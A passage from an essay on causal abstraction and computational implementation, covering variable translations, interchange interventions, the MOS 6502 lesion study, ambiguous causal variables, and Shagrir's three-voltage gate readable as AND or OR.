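Turning the coordinates back by 20 degrees gives two new variables that equal X1 and X2. This is a translation, a one-to-one redescription of a model's states in terms of new variables. The new mechanisms translate a state back into the old variables, apply the old mechanisms, and translate the result forward. Unlike a constructive abstraction, a translation loses no information, and every translation is an exact transformation. But an ordinary intervention on a new variable may be a more complicated operation on the old ones. Setting the new copy of X1 to 0 gives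 the first middle unit the value 0.34 X2 and the second 0.94 X2. The definition of an exact transformation allows interventionals because these values are new functions rather than constants.

The hand-built network doesn't need a translation, but it can show how one works. We can describe H1 and H2 by their sum and difference, from which we can recover the original values. Everything downstream depends only on the sum, so the sum can correspond to B1 and we can ignore the difference. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, for example, setting the sum to 0 while leaving the difference at 1 makes H1 equal to 0.5 and H2 equal to −0.5. No input produces these values, but the network gives the output it would give if the first pair matched.

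Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out which translations are harmless in this sense. Given groups of variables that each correspond to one high-level variable, a translation preserves every constructive abstraction built on those groups if and only if it recodes values within each group, possibly then moving the variables to new positions. Taking the sum and difference of H1 and H2 is one such translation. A translation that mixes groups breaks at least one of these abstractions, although it may preserve a particular one.

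### A circuit that ignores its own comparison

Geiger and colleagues use a second circuit, M*, to show what happens when a translation mixes groups. It has the same inputs, A1 to A4, and the same output, C, as the circuit that compares pairs, but its middle variables are D1 and D2. D1, like B1, is 1 if A1 equals A2. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. C copies D2, so nothing depends on D1.

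Setting D1 by hand never changes the output, whereas setting B1 in the original circuit can. The original circuit is not a constructive abstraction of M* when the inputs and outputs are matched in the obvious way, because B1 and B2 would each need their own middle variable, and whichever received D1 would have no influence on the output.

But M* can be translated into the original circuit. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. D2 records whether the two pairs gave the same result, so comparing it with the result for the first pair recovers the result for the second. On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, for example, M* has D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, so B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, as in the original circuit. The translation is reversible, because D1 and B2 together determine D2. C is now 1 exactly when B1 equals B2, so the translated M* is the circuit that compares pairs.

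Interventions on the original circuit now correspond to operations that rewire M*.

| Intervention on the original circuit | D1 in M* | D2 in M* |
|---|---|---|
| Set B1 to 1 | 1 | 1 if A3 equals A4, otherwise 0 |
| Set B1 to 0 | 0 | 0 if A3 equals A4, otherwise 1 |
| Set B2 to 1 | as before | 1 if A1 equals A2, otherwise 0 |
| Set B2 to 0 | as before | 0 if A1 equals A2, otherwise 1 |

The same text in the paper describes the operation in the first row as setting B1 to 0. That must be a slip, since B1 is D1 under the paper's translation and the operation sets D1 to 1.

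Changing D1 alone does not put M* into the state that stands for B1 = 1, because D2 must also stop depending on the first pair. Geiger and colleagues conclude that this whole operation represents "the first two shapes match" in M*, and that a set of states of its variables could not capture it. When the first pair does match, performing the operation does not change the circuit's behaviour, and in this sense they say that M* represents the match.

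### Which operations count as interventions

The definition limits these complicated operations by requiring the permitted interventionals to form an intervention algebra, which means that they combine as ordinary interventions do. The order of two interventionals makes no difference if they act on different variables, and the later one overrides the earlier if they act on the same variable. Setting the digits of a number works this way. Starting from 27, we can change the tens digit to 5 and the units digit to 1 in either order and get 51, and changing the tens digit again overrides the 5. So we may treat the digits as separate variables even though the system stores one number. An operation that reverses a variable's mechanism, so that it gives 0 where it gave 1, fails the second condition because doing it twice restores the original.

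This affects how we must define the operations in M*. Suppose we set B2 to 0 and then B1 to 1. If setting B1 to 1 always made D2 compare A3 with A4, as in the table, the second operation would undo the first, because D2 would again depend on the second pair. The operation must instead use M*'s current mechanisms. It recovers the current mechanism for B2 by comparing those of D1 and D2, keeps it, and recomputes D2 from the new B1 and that B2. After both operations, in either order, D1 is 1, D2 is 0, and C is 0, as in the original circuit. The table's entries are for an unaltered M*.

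The algebra therefore ensures that we can change one translated variable without changing the others. But such a change may be complicated to make in the actual device, and the device may never make a similar change on its own.

### The thesis about implementation

H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if some translation of L has H as a constructive abstraction. The hand-built network satisfies this definition with a trivial translation that changes nothing, and M* satisfies it with the translation above. Geiger and colleagues first propose abstraction-under-translation as a necessary condition for implementation, under the slogan "No Computation without Abstraction", and later accept it as a full analysis. They hold that a system implements a computation, relative to a class of permitted translations, if and only if the computation's causal model is an abstraction-under-translation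 of the system by a translation in that class.

If the class contains only the translation that changes nothing, the hand-built network implements the pair-comparing circuit and M* does not. If the class contains every translation, both implement it, but so does nearly any network that gives the right answers, by the theorem already mentioned. Rotations of a network's coordinates, like the 20-degree example, are a popular intermediate choice.

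They defend accepting even a very wide class on the grounds that an interventionist wants to know how to control a system and what would happen if things were different. For every such question about B1 and B2, M* gives the right answer under the corresponding operation. They accept that many people will feel that M* does not really compare the second pair, and think this is because we want more from a good explanation than implementation. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces. If she does so by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. A mapping that is foreign to how the system works gives much less reason to expect the same success on new stimuli.

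This reply separates two questions that the laptop and the rock seemed to raise together. One could object that the feeling about M* concerns the device rather than our explanations, since D1 is idle and no component compares A3 with A4. Anyone who accepts this objection will want the theory itself to exclude some translations. The thesis allows for such a restriction but doesn't specify it. The thesis also doesn't require B1 to mean anything. Geiger and colleagues allow that their condition may capture only a "syntactic" notion of implementation, and that a fuller notion may need representation.

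### When the match is imperfect

Real systems seldom satisfy the equation exactly. Approximate abstraction measures how close they come, which requires choosing how to score the difference between the translated state of L and the state of H, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarise the scores. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with an ordinary adding procedure and a coarse one that works only with multiples of ten. The translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 27 + 5, the ordinary procedure gives 32, which rounds to 30. The coarse one adds 20 and 0 and gives 20, which is 10 too low because rounding before adding loses the carry.

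If all last digits are equally likely, 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits produce a carry, so the average error is 4.5. Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern proposed in 2019 to use the largest error instead, which is 10 here. If we count only whether the answers agree, the coarse procedure is right 55 per cent of the time. If we test only numbers whose last digit is below 5, it is always right. An approximate claim of implementation is therefore incomplete unless it states how error is measured and over which inputs.

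Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. In M*, if D1 stands for B1 without the translation, copying D1 from one run into another never changes the output, but the algorithm predicts a change whenever the first pairs of the two runs give different results. The network and the algorithm agree on 128 of the 256 combinations of base and source, so the IIA is 50 per cent. Letting D2 stand for B2 also gives 50 per cent, because copying D2 carries over the source run's whole answer. With the translation, both figures are 100 per cent. If base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

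A small mismatch also bears on whether a system can make mistakes. Suppose a network behaves like the circuit except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. Strictly speaking, it perfectly implements a different algorithm, one with that exception built in. We can say that it misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, even though that algorithm fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this preference might be justified because the algorithm is simpler, or because a larger system treats the network's answer as an error and tends to correct it.

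Zaghw and colleagues tested approximate abstraction on artificial data that they generated from two concepts and some irrelevant factors, so they knew the true concepts. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. They changed one concept in a reference network by editing the group of units that held it, and used a fitted translation to carry the edit over to other networks. Of ten further networks, only four reconstructed the data well enough to keep. In those four, the error after the edits was at most 0.012 on a normalised scale, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction alone. They present this as an illustration, since they had designed the networks to suit the way they generated the data.

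### One framework for the different definitions

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, point out that there is no agreement about which of the many related definitions suits which situation. They restate these definitions in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. They start from queries, which are ways of using a model, such as computing its output on a given input after setting a certain variable. An abstraction pairs queries on the low-level and high-level models so that translating the values and then answering the high-level query gives the same result as answering the low-level query and then translating the result. Category theorists call this pattern a natural transformation.

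The pairing can go in either direction. An upward abstraction starts from particular interventions on the low-level model, such as setting H3 and H4 to 0, and finds the high-level intervention for each. Exact transformations are upward abstractions. A downward abstraction starts from a high-level query, such as setting B2 to a value yet to be chosen, and finds the low-level query that answers it. Lorenz and Tull think that constructive abstraction is more fundamentally downward, although most papers present it as upward. Their framework also covers abstractions based on interchange interventions, abstractions that involve a translation, and comparisons between quantum circuits and ordinary causal models.

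It also led them to a stricter condition, mechanism-level abstraction, which constructive abstraction does not guarantee. Under this condition, each mechanism of the high-level model, not just each variable, must correspond to its own arrangement of low-level parts that does the same job. The hand-built network appears to meet this condition for the values that inputs produce, because the weights into H1 and H2 compare the first pair, those into H3 and H4 compare the second, and the rest of the network compares the results. As it stands, M* has no part that compares only the second pair.

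## A microprocessor tested transistor by transistor: choosing the variables of the hardware model

The definition of causal abstraction starts from a low-level model that already has variables, but hardware does not come with a list of them. Someone modeling a chip could choose its transistors, logic gates, registers or whole words of memory. Even an accurate and complete model at one of these levels may give little idea of how the chip works.

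In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the methods neuroscientists use on brains would reveal the organisation of a device engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had stripped the casing from several of these chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3510 transistors connect. A program based on that wiring simulates the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run old video games.

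Jonas and Kording tested the transistors one at a time on three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They forced each transistor's input high so that it stayed on, started each game, and recorded whether the system drew the first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1565 |

The four counts add up to 3511, one more than the number of transistors, so at least one published figure must be slightly off.

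The 186 transistors in the third row each seem necessary for one particular game, but they perform simple functions inside parts such as adders, which any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call the finding of a "Donkey Kong transistor" "grossly misleading".

A single gate shows how a general-purpose part can look specialised. A NAND gate outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. In a chip of this kind, it can consist of two transistors in series between the output wire and ground, with another component that keeps the wire high unless both are on. If the first transistor is stuck on, the gate ignores its first input and outputs the reverse of its second. Its output is then wrong only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1. A game that never produces that combination while starting up will run as before. For the same reason, the 1565 changes that did no harm don't show that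 those transistors are idle.

Engineers instead describe the 6502 as repeatedly fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, and then changing its registers (one-byte stores) or exchanging data with the rest of the machine. Its arithmetic unit adds using a chain of one-bit adders built from gates, which are built from transistors. None of this hierarchy appears in the table. The experiment recorded one yes-or-no result per game, and starting a game uses most parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the lesions if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

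Their other analyses did little better. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Using a statistical method for inferring influence from recorded activity, Jonas and Kording correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall they missed the influence in the other direction. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of these tracked the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing. They did not regard this as an important insight into how the chip processes information.

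Jonas and Kording could record all of the chip's activity, as one might imagine doing with a brain, but they had no hypothesis about what groups of transistors do. They remark that they could have searched for adders had they known that a processor contains them. Causal abstraction requires such a hypothesis because it can only test an algorithm and a grouping of variables that someone has already proposed.

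### Transistors, gates, registers and words

The level we choose for the model's variables determines which hypotheses we can test. Suppose the chip adds 27 and 5, which in binary are 00011011 and 00000101. Each one-bit adder handles one column and passes a carry to the adder on its left, and the result is 00100000, or 32. If we force the carry out of the rightmost column to 0 during this addition, the result becomes 00011110, or 30. We would expect this result if the chip adds column by column, because that carry is worth 2.

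A model that contains only registers has no variable for the carry, so it can represent that the chip adds but can't distinguish column-by-column addition from any other method. A model of gates contains the carry as the output of one gate. A model of transistors can also be used to test for the carry, but only by someone who knows which of the 3510 variables to look at. The low-level model must therefore be detailed enough to contain everything the algorithm's variables correspond to. Extra detail does no harm in principle, since an abstraction may ignore it.

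The same physical change can also be a different kind of operation at different levels. Forcing a transistor on is an ordinary intervention in the transistor model, where it sets one variable to a constant. In the gate model it is an interventional, because it replaces a NAND gate's function with one that inverts the second input. In a register model it may have no counterpart, because it alters part of the machinery that computes a register's value. Damaging transistors one at a time is therefore a poor way to learn about registers.

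Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, points out that a "memory location" in an abstract machine might correspond to a fixed place in the hardware or to a virtual address whose physical position changes as the program runs. He believes that the definitions of most abstract machines, including the Turing machine, do not specify which. A designer can stipulate one or the other. But if memory locations are virtual addresses, a word can move from one group of transistors to another, so the low-level model also needs variables that represent where each word currently is.

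### When setting a variable is ambiguous

Woodward argues that some sets of variables are better than others for causal analysis, even when all of them describe the system correctly. Among other things, he favors variables that we can set independently of one another, that have definite effects when set, and whose relationships hold across a wide range of circumstances. In his view, once we aim at causal explanation, the nature of the system determines which variables serve that aim, so causal claims are not a matter of taste.

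Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a hypothetical example of a variable that lacks definite effects. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which in their example causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
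| High | High | High | 0.3 |

If a doctor brings a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the risk is 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how the doctor does it. In the example, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, and the two are independent. The overall risk is about 0.48, so the treatment could greatly lower or raise it. People whose total cholesterol is medium without treatment have a risk of about 0.61, which matches neither result. Randomising patients does not help, because a trial would measure the effect of whatever mixture its diet or drug happened to produce, and its data would not show that another diet could do the opposite.

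Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that the risk is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, whatever the mix of HDL and LDL. Setting total cholesterol now has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease, caused by HDL, whose probability at the medium level is 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if LDL is high. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong (2022) argues more generally that whether an intervention on a variable is well defined depends on which effect we want to know about, so an ambiguity in one study is no reason to abandon the variable altogether.

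Such ill-defined variables can also mislead the standard methods for inferring causes from data, as *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso) illustrates.

A chip has similar variables, such as the number of 1s among a register's eight bits. In binary, both 27 and 15 contain four 1s, so "set the count to four" might mean storing either number. If the next instruction adds 5, the result is 32 in one case and 20 in the other. The count is therefore a bad variable for explaining addition, though a good one for explaining a circuit that reports whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Jonas and Kording averaged switching activity over regions of the chip to imitate brain recordings. These averages have the same defect, because many different switching patterns produce the same average and may have different effects.

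### A register and its own bits

The number in a register is a good variable for explaining addition, but we can't put it in the same model as the register's eight bits and treat all nine variables alike. No intervention can set the number to 27 while leaving the bits at 00000101, because the number is nothing over and above the bits. We also can't isolate the number's own influence on the sum. An intervention on one variable should leave the other causes of the effect unchanged, but the bits are causes of the sum, and changing the number always changes at least one of them. On a strict reading of this requirement, the number would have no effects of its own, and only the bits would affect the sum. By the same reasoning, the bits would have no effects of their own either, and only the transistors would.

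Woodward, whom Dong follows, revises the conditions for models that contain both a variable and what it consists of, so that the route from an intervention through the parts to the effect no longer counts as a side route. Causal abstraction instead uses two models, with the bits in the low-level model and the number in the high-level model, so we can set every variable within each model independently. The maps τ and ω connect the models, so that setting the eight bits to 00011011 counts as setting the number to 27. The question of whether the bits or the number causes the effect doesn't arise within either model.

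An ambiguous intervention then violates the equation that defines an exact transformation. Suppose the high-level model contains total cholesterol and heart disease, and the low-level model contains HDL and LDL as well. In the first version of the example, two low-level interventions both count as setting total cholesterol to medium, but they lead to heart disease risks of 0.1 and 0.8. No single high-level result can match both, so the high-level model is not an abstraction. In the second version, both lead to a risk of 0.3 and the equation holds. An exact transformation guarantees that the permitted interventions on each high-level variable have unambiguous effects on the high-level model's own variables. Similarly, a voltage can stand for 1 or 0 in a model of gates because every voltage in the relevant range has the same effect on the next gate.

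### Ranking levels by causal influence

Several levels can pass this test at once, and some researchers want a measure that selects the best. From 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues used one called effective information. The procedure forces the system into each of its possible states equally often and observes the next state. The measure is the number of bits that the next state carries, on average, about the state we forced. If P(t | s) is the probability that the system goes to t after we set it to s, and P(t) is the average of those probabilities over all s, then

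effective information = the average over s of Σ P(t | s) log₂ (P(t | s) / P(t)), summing over t.

High values mean that different causes reliably have different effects. Hoel claims that a coarse description can score higher than the detailed one it is derived from, and he regards the highest-scoring level as the one where the system's causal structure is most informative.

Suppose a system has four states, a, b, c and d. From a or b, it goes to a, b or c with equal probability. From c, it goes to any of the four with equal probability. From d, it stays in d. The system's effective information is about 0.69 bits. If we merge a, b and c into a single state G and weight them equally, G goes to d with probability 1/12 and otherwise stays in G. The effective information of this two-state description is about 0.79 bits, and no other grouping of the four states gives a higher value. Merging the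 states removes some of the noise, and here that reduction outweighs the loss of detail.

Eberhardt and Lee replied in 2022 that interventions on variables chosen in this way can be seriously ambiguous. In the example, setting the system to G leads to d with probability 1/4 if we put it in state c, and never if we put it in a or b. The figure of 1/12 depends on weighting the three states equally, and nothing in the system determines that weighting. Eberhardt and Lee attribute the ambiguity to this kind of averaging.

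Eberhardt and Lee also object that the result can depend on whether we first merge states or leave out an intermediate step. They think the order should make no difference. Suppose a and b always lead to c, with everything else as before. Over one step, G still leads to d with probability 1/12. If we start in G and apply the two-state description twice, the probability of being in d after two steps is about 0.16. If we instead follow the four original states for two steps and then average over a, b and c, it is about 0.27.

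Exact abstraction would reject G because its members have different effects. An approximate version might accept G, but only with a stated error. A defender of effective information could reply that real systems are noisy and some averaging is unavoidable. This is a fair point about brains, but a weaker one about the 6502, whose simulation is deterministic. Since a system can run several algorithms at different levels of detail, a ranking would only help us choose which to use as an explanation.

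### What makes the low-level model true

Jonas and Kording made all their lesions in a simulation. The team that traced the wiring could not photograph one layer of the chip, and inferred 1018 further transistors from the layout of the rest. The simulation runs the games, which is good evidence that it models the intact chip correctly. This is weaker evidence that it models a damaged chip correctly, because a transistor stuck on in real silicon might draw a large current and heat its neighbours, which a model made of switches and wires would leave out.

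This is an instance of a more general objection to causal abstraction as an account of implementation. The definition relates two models, as Geiger and colleagues accept, while implementation is supposed to relate a computation to a physical object. If nothing constrains how we model the hardware, the triviality problem returns. We could describe the rock with a false causal model, prove that some algorithm is an abstraction of that model, and conclude that the rock runs the algorithm.

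Rescorla's theory, descriptivism, addresses the missing link between the hardware and its model. It holds that a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes the system. Rescorla first converts the model into a set of states, a set of inputs, a rule for the next state and, if there is one, a starting state. The description is accurate if the system can be in each state, can receive each input, would move from any state, given any input, to the next state specified by the rule, and begins in the starting state, if there is one, unless something interferes or breaks.

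His example is the controller of a lift that serves two floors. It has four buttons and four states, one for each combination of floor and open or closed door. One of its rules is that if the door is closed on the first floor and someone presses "up", the lift moves to the second floor with the door closed. A physical lift implements the controller if it has the door and buttons, would follow all the rules, and starts on the first floor with the door open.

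An accurate description need not be complete, so the same computer can implement both a high-level program and a model of its circuits. But a computer does not literally implement an idealised model, however useful that model may be. For example, a desktop computer with finite memory does not implement a model with infinite memory. Rescorla's third condition is a counterfactual, and he leaves its interpretation open, so an interventionist can read it as a claim about what happens when someone puts the system into a state.

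His conditions give a reasonable answer to the objection when applied to the low-level model. The transistor model is true of the 6502 if the chip's transistors can be in the states it lists and would change as it describes. The lift is an easy case because its states are already physical. "The carry is 1" is not a physical description, so we have to know which state of the chip counts as a carry before we can ask whether it is accurate. The maps between models specify this. Descriptivism can therefore connect the hardware to the low-level model, and causal abstraction can connect that model to the algorithm.

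Rescorla treats implementation as a primitive concept, like cause or person, and also leaves undefined how a model determines its list of states and rules. For him, scientists' practice determines how to read a model. A table of transitions could just as well encode a different set of instructions, and only the accepted interpretation excludes the odd readings. This will not satisfy someone who wants purely physical facts to distinguish the laptop from the rock. Rescorla would answer that few interesting concepts have that kind of definition.

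Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, thinks that cognitive science can do without a theory of what it is to compute. Researchers model traffic with the equations of fluids and disinformation with the equations of epidemics, without first defining what makes traffic a fluid. He argues that computational models likewise supply a language for describing causal structure in the brain, and that they succeed when they describe it well. If he is right, the definition of "computer" is irrelevant to explanation, but the question about the hardware model remains. Explaining the 6502 by its adders still relies on the chip having parts that would respond to interventions as adders do, whether or not we call the chip a computer.

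## A gate that can be read as AND or as OR: more than one computation in one device

Engineers who describe a chip by its gates have already decided which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. Shagrir describes a device for which two such decisions work equally well. It has two input wires and one output wire, and each wire carries a low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6 volts) or high (7 to 10 volts) voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

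If only high counts as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If middle counts as 1 too, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the device is an OR gate.

| Inputs | Output | Low and middle count as 0 | Middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| High, middle | Middle | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
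| High, low | Middle | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| Middle, high | Middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Middle, low | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Shagrir calls this simultaneous implementation, and Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf call it the indeterminacy of computation. The claim is much weaker than Putnam's about the rock. Each reading gives the same voltage the same digit every time, and the table covers every possible input, including those nobody has tried. Engineers also ordinarily group voltages into ranges.

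### Why interventions cannot choose

The low-level model has three variables, one for each wire, and each can be low, middle or high. The model of an AND gate also has three variables, with values 0 and 1. We match each wire to one of these variables and translate low and middle as 0 and high as 1. Setting a wire to middle then counts as setting its variable to 0.

We can leave each wire alone or set it to one of three levels, which gives 64 interventions. If we set the output wire, the AND model's output takes the matching value. If we leave it alone, the nine rows of the table show that the translated output always matches AND's. The AND model is therefore a constructive abstraction of the device. The same reasoning works for OR, with middle translated as 1. Both maps assign a value to every voltage level, so neither reading depends on ignoring awkward states, as the reading of the hand-built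 network did.

Geiger and colleagues make implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, but narrowing that class doesn't rule out either reading, because both need only the translation that changes nothing. The readings differ in which values they merge afterwards, since AND merges low with middle and OR merges middle with high. They are equally detailed, and we can't derive either from the other because each separates two values that the other merges. With bubble sort, by contrast, we can derive the coarser versions from the original algorithm.

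Larger circuits can be ambiguous in the same way. Shagrir describes a second device whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If only high counts as 1, this is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ. If middle counts as 1 too, it is another OR gate. Suppose we send the same two inputs to both devices. On the first reading, the pair adds two binary digits, with XOR giving the units digit and AND the carry. Two high inputs produce high and middle, or 1 and 0, which is binary for 2. On the second reading, both devices are OR gates, and the same voltages are 1 and 1. So even whether a calculator's circuit computes a carry depends on how we group the voltages. The same method works for circuits with any number of gates.

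A third device outputs high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. It is an AND gate on both groupings. But when both inputs are middle, it computes 0 from two 0s on one grouping and 1 from two 1s on the other. Even someone who knows that the device is an AND gate can't tell from the voltages alone which digits it is processing.

### What the voltages represent

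Shagrir accepts that the first device implements both gates and doesn't fault a theory of implementation for that result. He argues that computing takes more than implementing. Suppose one person adds with the pair of three-level devices and another adds with ordinary two-level gates. We would say that their circuits perform the same computation, although only the first also implements two OR gates. If the first person later used the circuit for a task that relies on the OR gates, we would no longer say this. Nothing inside the circuit has changed, so something outside it must determine which computation it performs.

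He thinks it is content, meaning the numbers, objects or properties that the voltages stand for. If low and middle stand for apples and high stands for oranges, the three-level gate computes AND. If middle comes to stand for oranges instead, the gate computes OR. The computation depends on which voltages share a content, so it would still be AND if low and middle both stood for green and high stood for red.

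A defender of causal abstraction can accept this as an extra condition, that the map may merge two values only if they represent the same thing. Interventions would still test whether a reading works, and if several do, the computation would be the one that fits what the values represent. Geiger and colleagues allow for something similar, since they link the choice of permitted transformations to the dispute over whether implementation requires representation.

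The condition is only as clear as the notion of content it relies on, and philosophers disagree about how an internal variable comes to represent anything. If the voltages represent apples only because a user takes them to, the user determines whether the gate computes AND or OR. A gate lying unconnected in a drawer is a further problem, because it represents nothing. Shagrir concedes that his argument here does not deal directly with such systems, and he relies on a separate argument that all computing systems have content.

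### What the gate is connected to

Gualtiero Piccinini defends a mechanistic account, on which a computing system is a mechanism with the function of computing. Shagrir reports that Piccinini agrees that something outside the gate must settle whether it computes AND or OR, but denies that this has to be content. The gate's connections to a keyboard and a display, or in an animal to sensory receptors and muscle fibres, may be enough. Suppose the output wire drives an arm that moves when the voltage is high and stays still otherwise. Low and middle voltages then have the same effect, which is a reason to group them and call the device an AND gate.

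Causal abstraction gives the same answer if we add the arm to both models. On the OR reading, setting the output to 1 is ambiguous, as setting total cholesterol was, because the arm moves if the wire is high but not if it is middle. The OR model therefore fails as an account of how the device controls the arm, although it remains an abstraction of the device without the arm. In this case, interventions on the larger low-level model can distinguish the AND and OR readings, which interventions on the gate alone could not do.

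Shagrir replies with a different arm, which makes a large movement when the voltage is high, a medium one when it is middle and none when it is low. We can count the medium movement as moving or as not moving, so the gate can again be read as AND or as OR. Considering what the arm reaches may not settle the matter, because even if only a large movement reaches the apples in question, a medium one might still reach small apples. He leaves open that a wider account could work, but says nobody has shown that one does without bringing in content.

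The ambiguity can last as long as every downstream part responds differently to each of the three levels. It ends at a part that responds to middle as it does to low or as it does to high, such as a latch that either opens or stays shut. Many real devices contain such a part, which makes Piccinini's proposal more plausible for them than for the second arm. But a gate could also drive two latches, acting as an AND gate for one that opens only at high and as an OR gate for one that opens at middle or high.

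Shagrir describes a similar case, where low stands for apples, middle and high stand for oranges, and the arm moves only at high. OR explains how the device sorts the fruit, and AND explains when the arm moves. He takes this to support the view that content helps determine which computation a device performs, because scientists offer computational explanations of tasks that involve content, such as detecting the edges of objects in an image. One could equally conclude that the device performs both computations and that each explains something different.

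### Taking the whole table as the computation

Joe Dewhurst, also a mechanist, avoids the choice. He holds that the gate's computational identity is its full pattern of physical transitions, shown in the first two columns of the table, and that AND and OR are coarser descriptions that depend on what we take the voltages to represent. Dimitri Coelho Mollo amends this by replacing the voltages with three neutral labels, so that devices made of different materials can have the same computational identity.

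In the terms of causal abstraction, the three-level model is an abstraction of the exact voltages, and the AND and OR models are both abstractions of the three-level model. Effective information, the measure Hoel uses to rank levels, is also higher for the three-level model. If we force every pair of inputs equally often, it is about 0.99 bits for that model and 0.81 bits for each of the other two. AND and OR must tie on any measure based on the table alone, because swapping low and high throughout the table leaves it unchanged but turns one grouping into the other.

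The drawback is that very few devices perform the same computation. An adder made of two-level gates and an adder made of three-level gates would compute different things. Coelho Mollo accepts this, since a three-level device can do more. But Shagrir points out that if the gate responded differently to 0–1 volt and to 1.5–3 volts, its computation would not be the one we had ascribed to it. Dewhurst admits that, taken to its extreme, his view might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent, and he is unsure how to respond. He suggests letting experts say which properties matter for the phenomenon they want to explain. Shagrir answers that this could make two different devices equivalent only by counting one of the coarser descriptions as the computation after all.

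Someone who thinks the microprocessor's adders explain its arithmetic is also unlikely to want to say that its real computation is the pattern of voltages across 3510 transistors.

### Choosing a description for a purpose

Curtis-Trudel treats implementation as a relation between a physical system, a computation and a labelling scheme, which groups the system's physical states and assigns a value to each group. He compares this with the logician Gottlob Frege's example of a pile of playing cards, where the number is 52 if we count cards and one if we count packs. This doesn't make counting arbitrary, because the question we ask fixes what to count.

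Engineers group voltages around two values because circuits in modern chips distinguish two stable voltages, one near 0 and one of 2 or 3 volts. Calling the higher voltage 1 is a convention, and some early electronic computers did the opposite. The choice of scheme for the brain is an open empirical question.

The map τ in causal abstraction is a labelling scheme in this sense, since it also groups states and assigns values. Causal abstraction can therefore adopt the proposal with little change. The device then implements AND under one map and OR under the other. Causal abstraction can also be stricter, because it requires the match to hold under interventions, whereas Curtis-Trudel requires only that the system's states and transitions match the computation's under the scheme.

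He doubts that any informative general account can settle which scheme to prefer, and he accepts that scientists who use different schemes may sometimes talk past each other. The proposal works best when someone has a question about the device, and it is less satisfying when the question is which computation an animal's brain performed before any scientists were interested in it.

### Plural or relative to an observer

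The gate gives little support to the idea that a device computes whatever we say it does. There are three ways to divide three voltage levels into two groups, and one of them fails. Suppose low and high count as one digit and middle as the other. Two low inputs give a low output, but one low and one high input give a middle output, so the same input digits give different output digits. The other two groupings work, but neither makes the device an XOR gate, whichever group we call 1. We choose the grouping, but the gate's behaviour determines whether it yields a computation, and which one.

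The device therefore implements AND under one map and OR under another, and both would be true even if nobody had noticed. The gate alone does not settle which of them is *the* computation it performs. Anyone who wants a single answer must base it on representational content, the gate's surroundings or the purpose of the description. That answer depends on an observer only if the basis for choosing it does.

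### The gate in arguments about consciousness

The difference matters for computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. Whether a creature is in pain doesn't seem to depend on how anyone describes the creature.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, conclude that computation is an observer-dependent description and so cannot ground consciousness. They extend this to mechanistic accounts. They argue that two physically different systems performing the same computation share an abstract type. Tying the type to mechanisms narrows it, they say, but someone still has to decide which systems belong to it. This last step is weak in general, because needing a person to pick out the members of a class does not make membership depend on that person. The three-level gate is a better case for them, since the physical facts about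 it do not favour AND over OR. But it only damages a theory on which experience depends on one reading and not the other. A functionalist could hold that experience depends on the full three-level pattern, or on every computation the system implements. The second option has the awkward consequence that a large enough machine made of such gates might have two minds at once.

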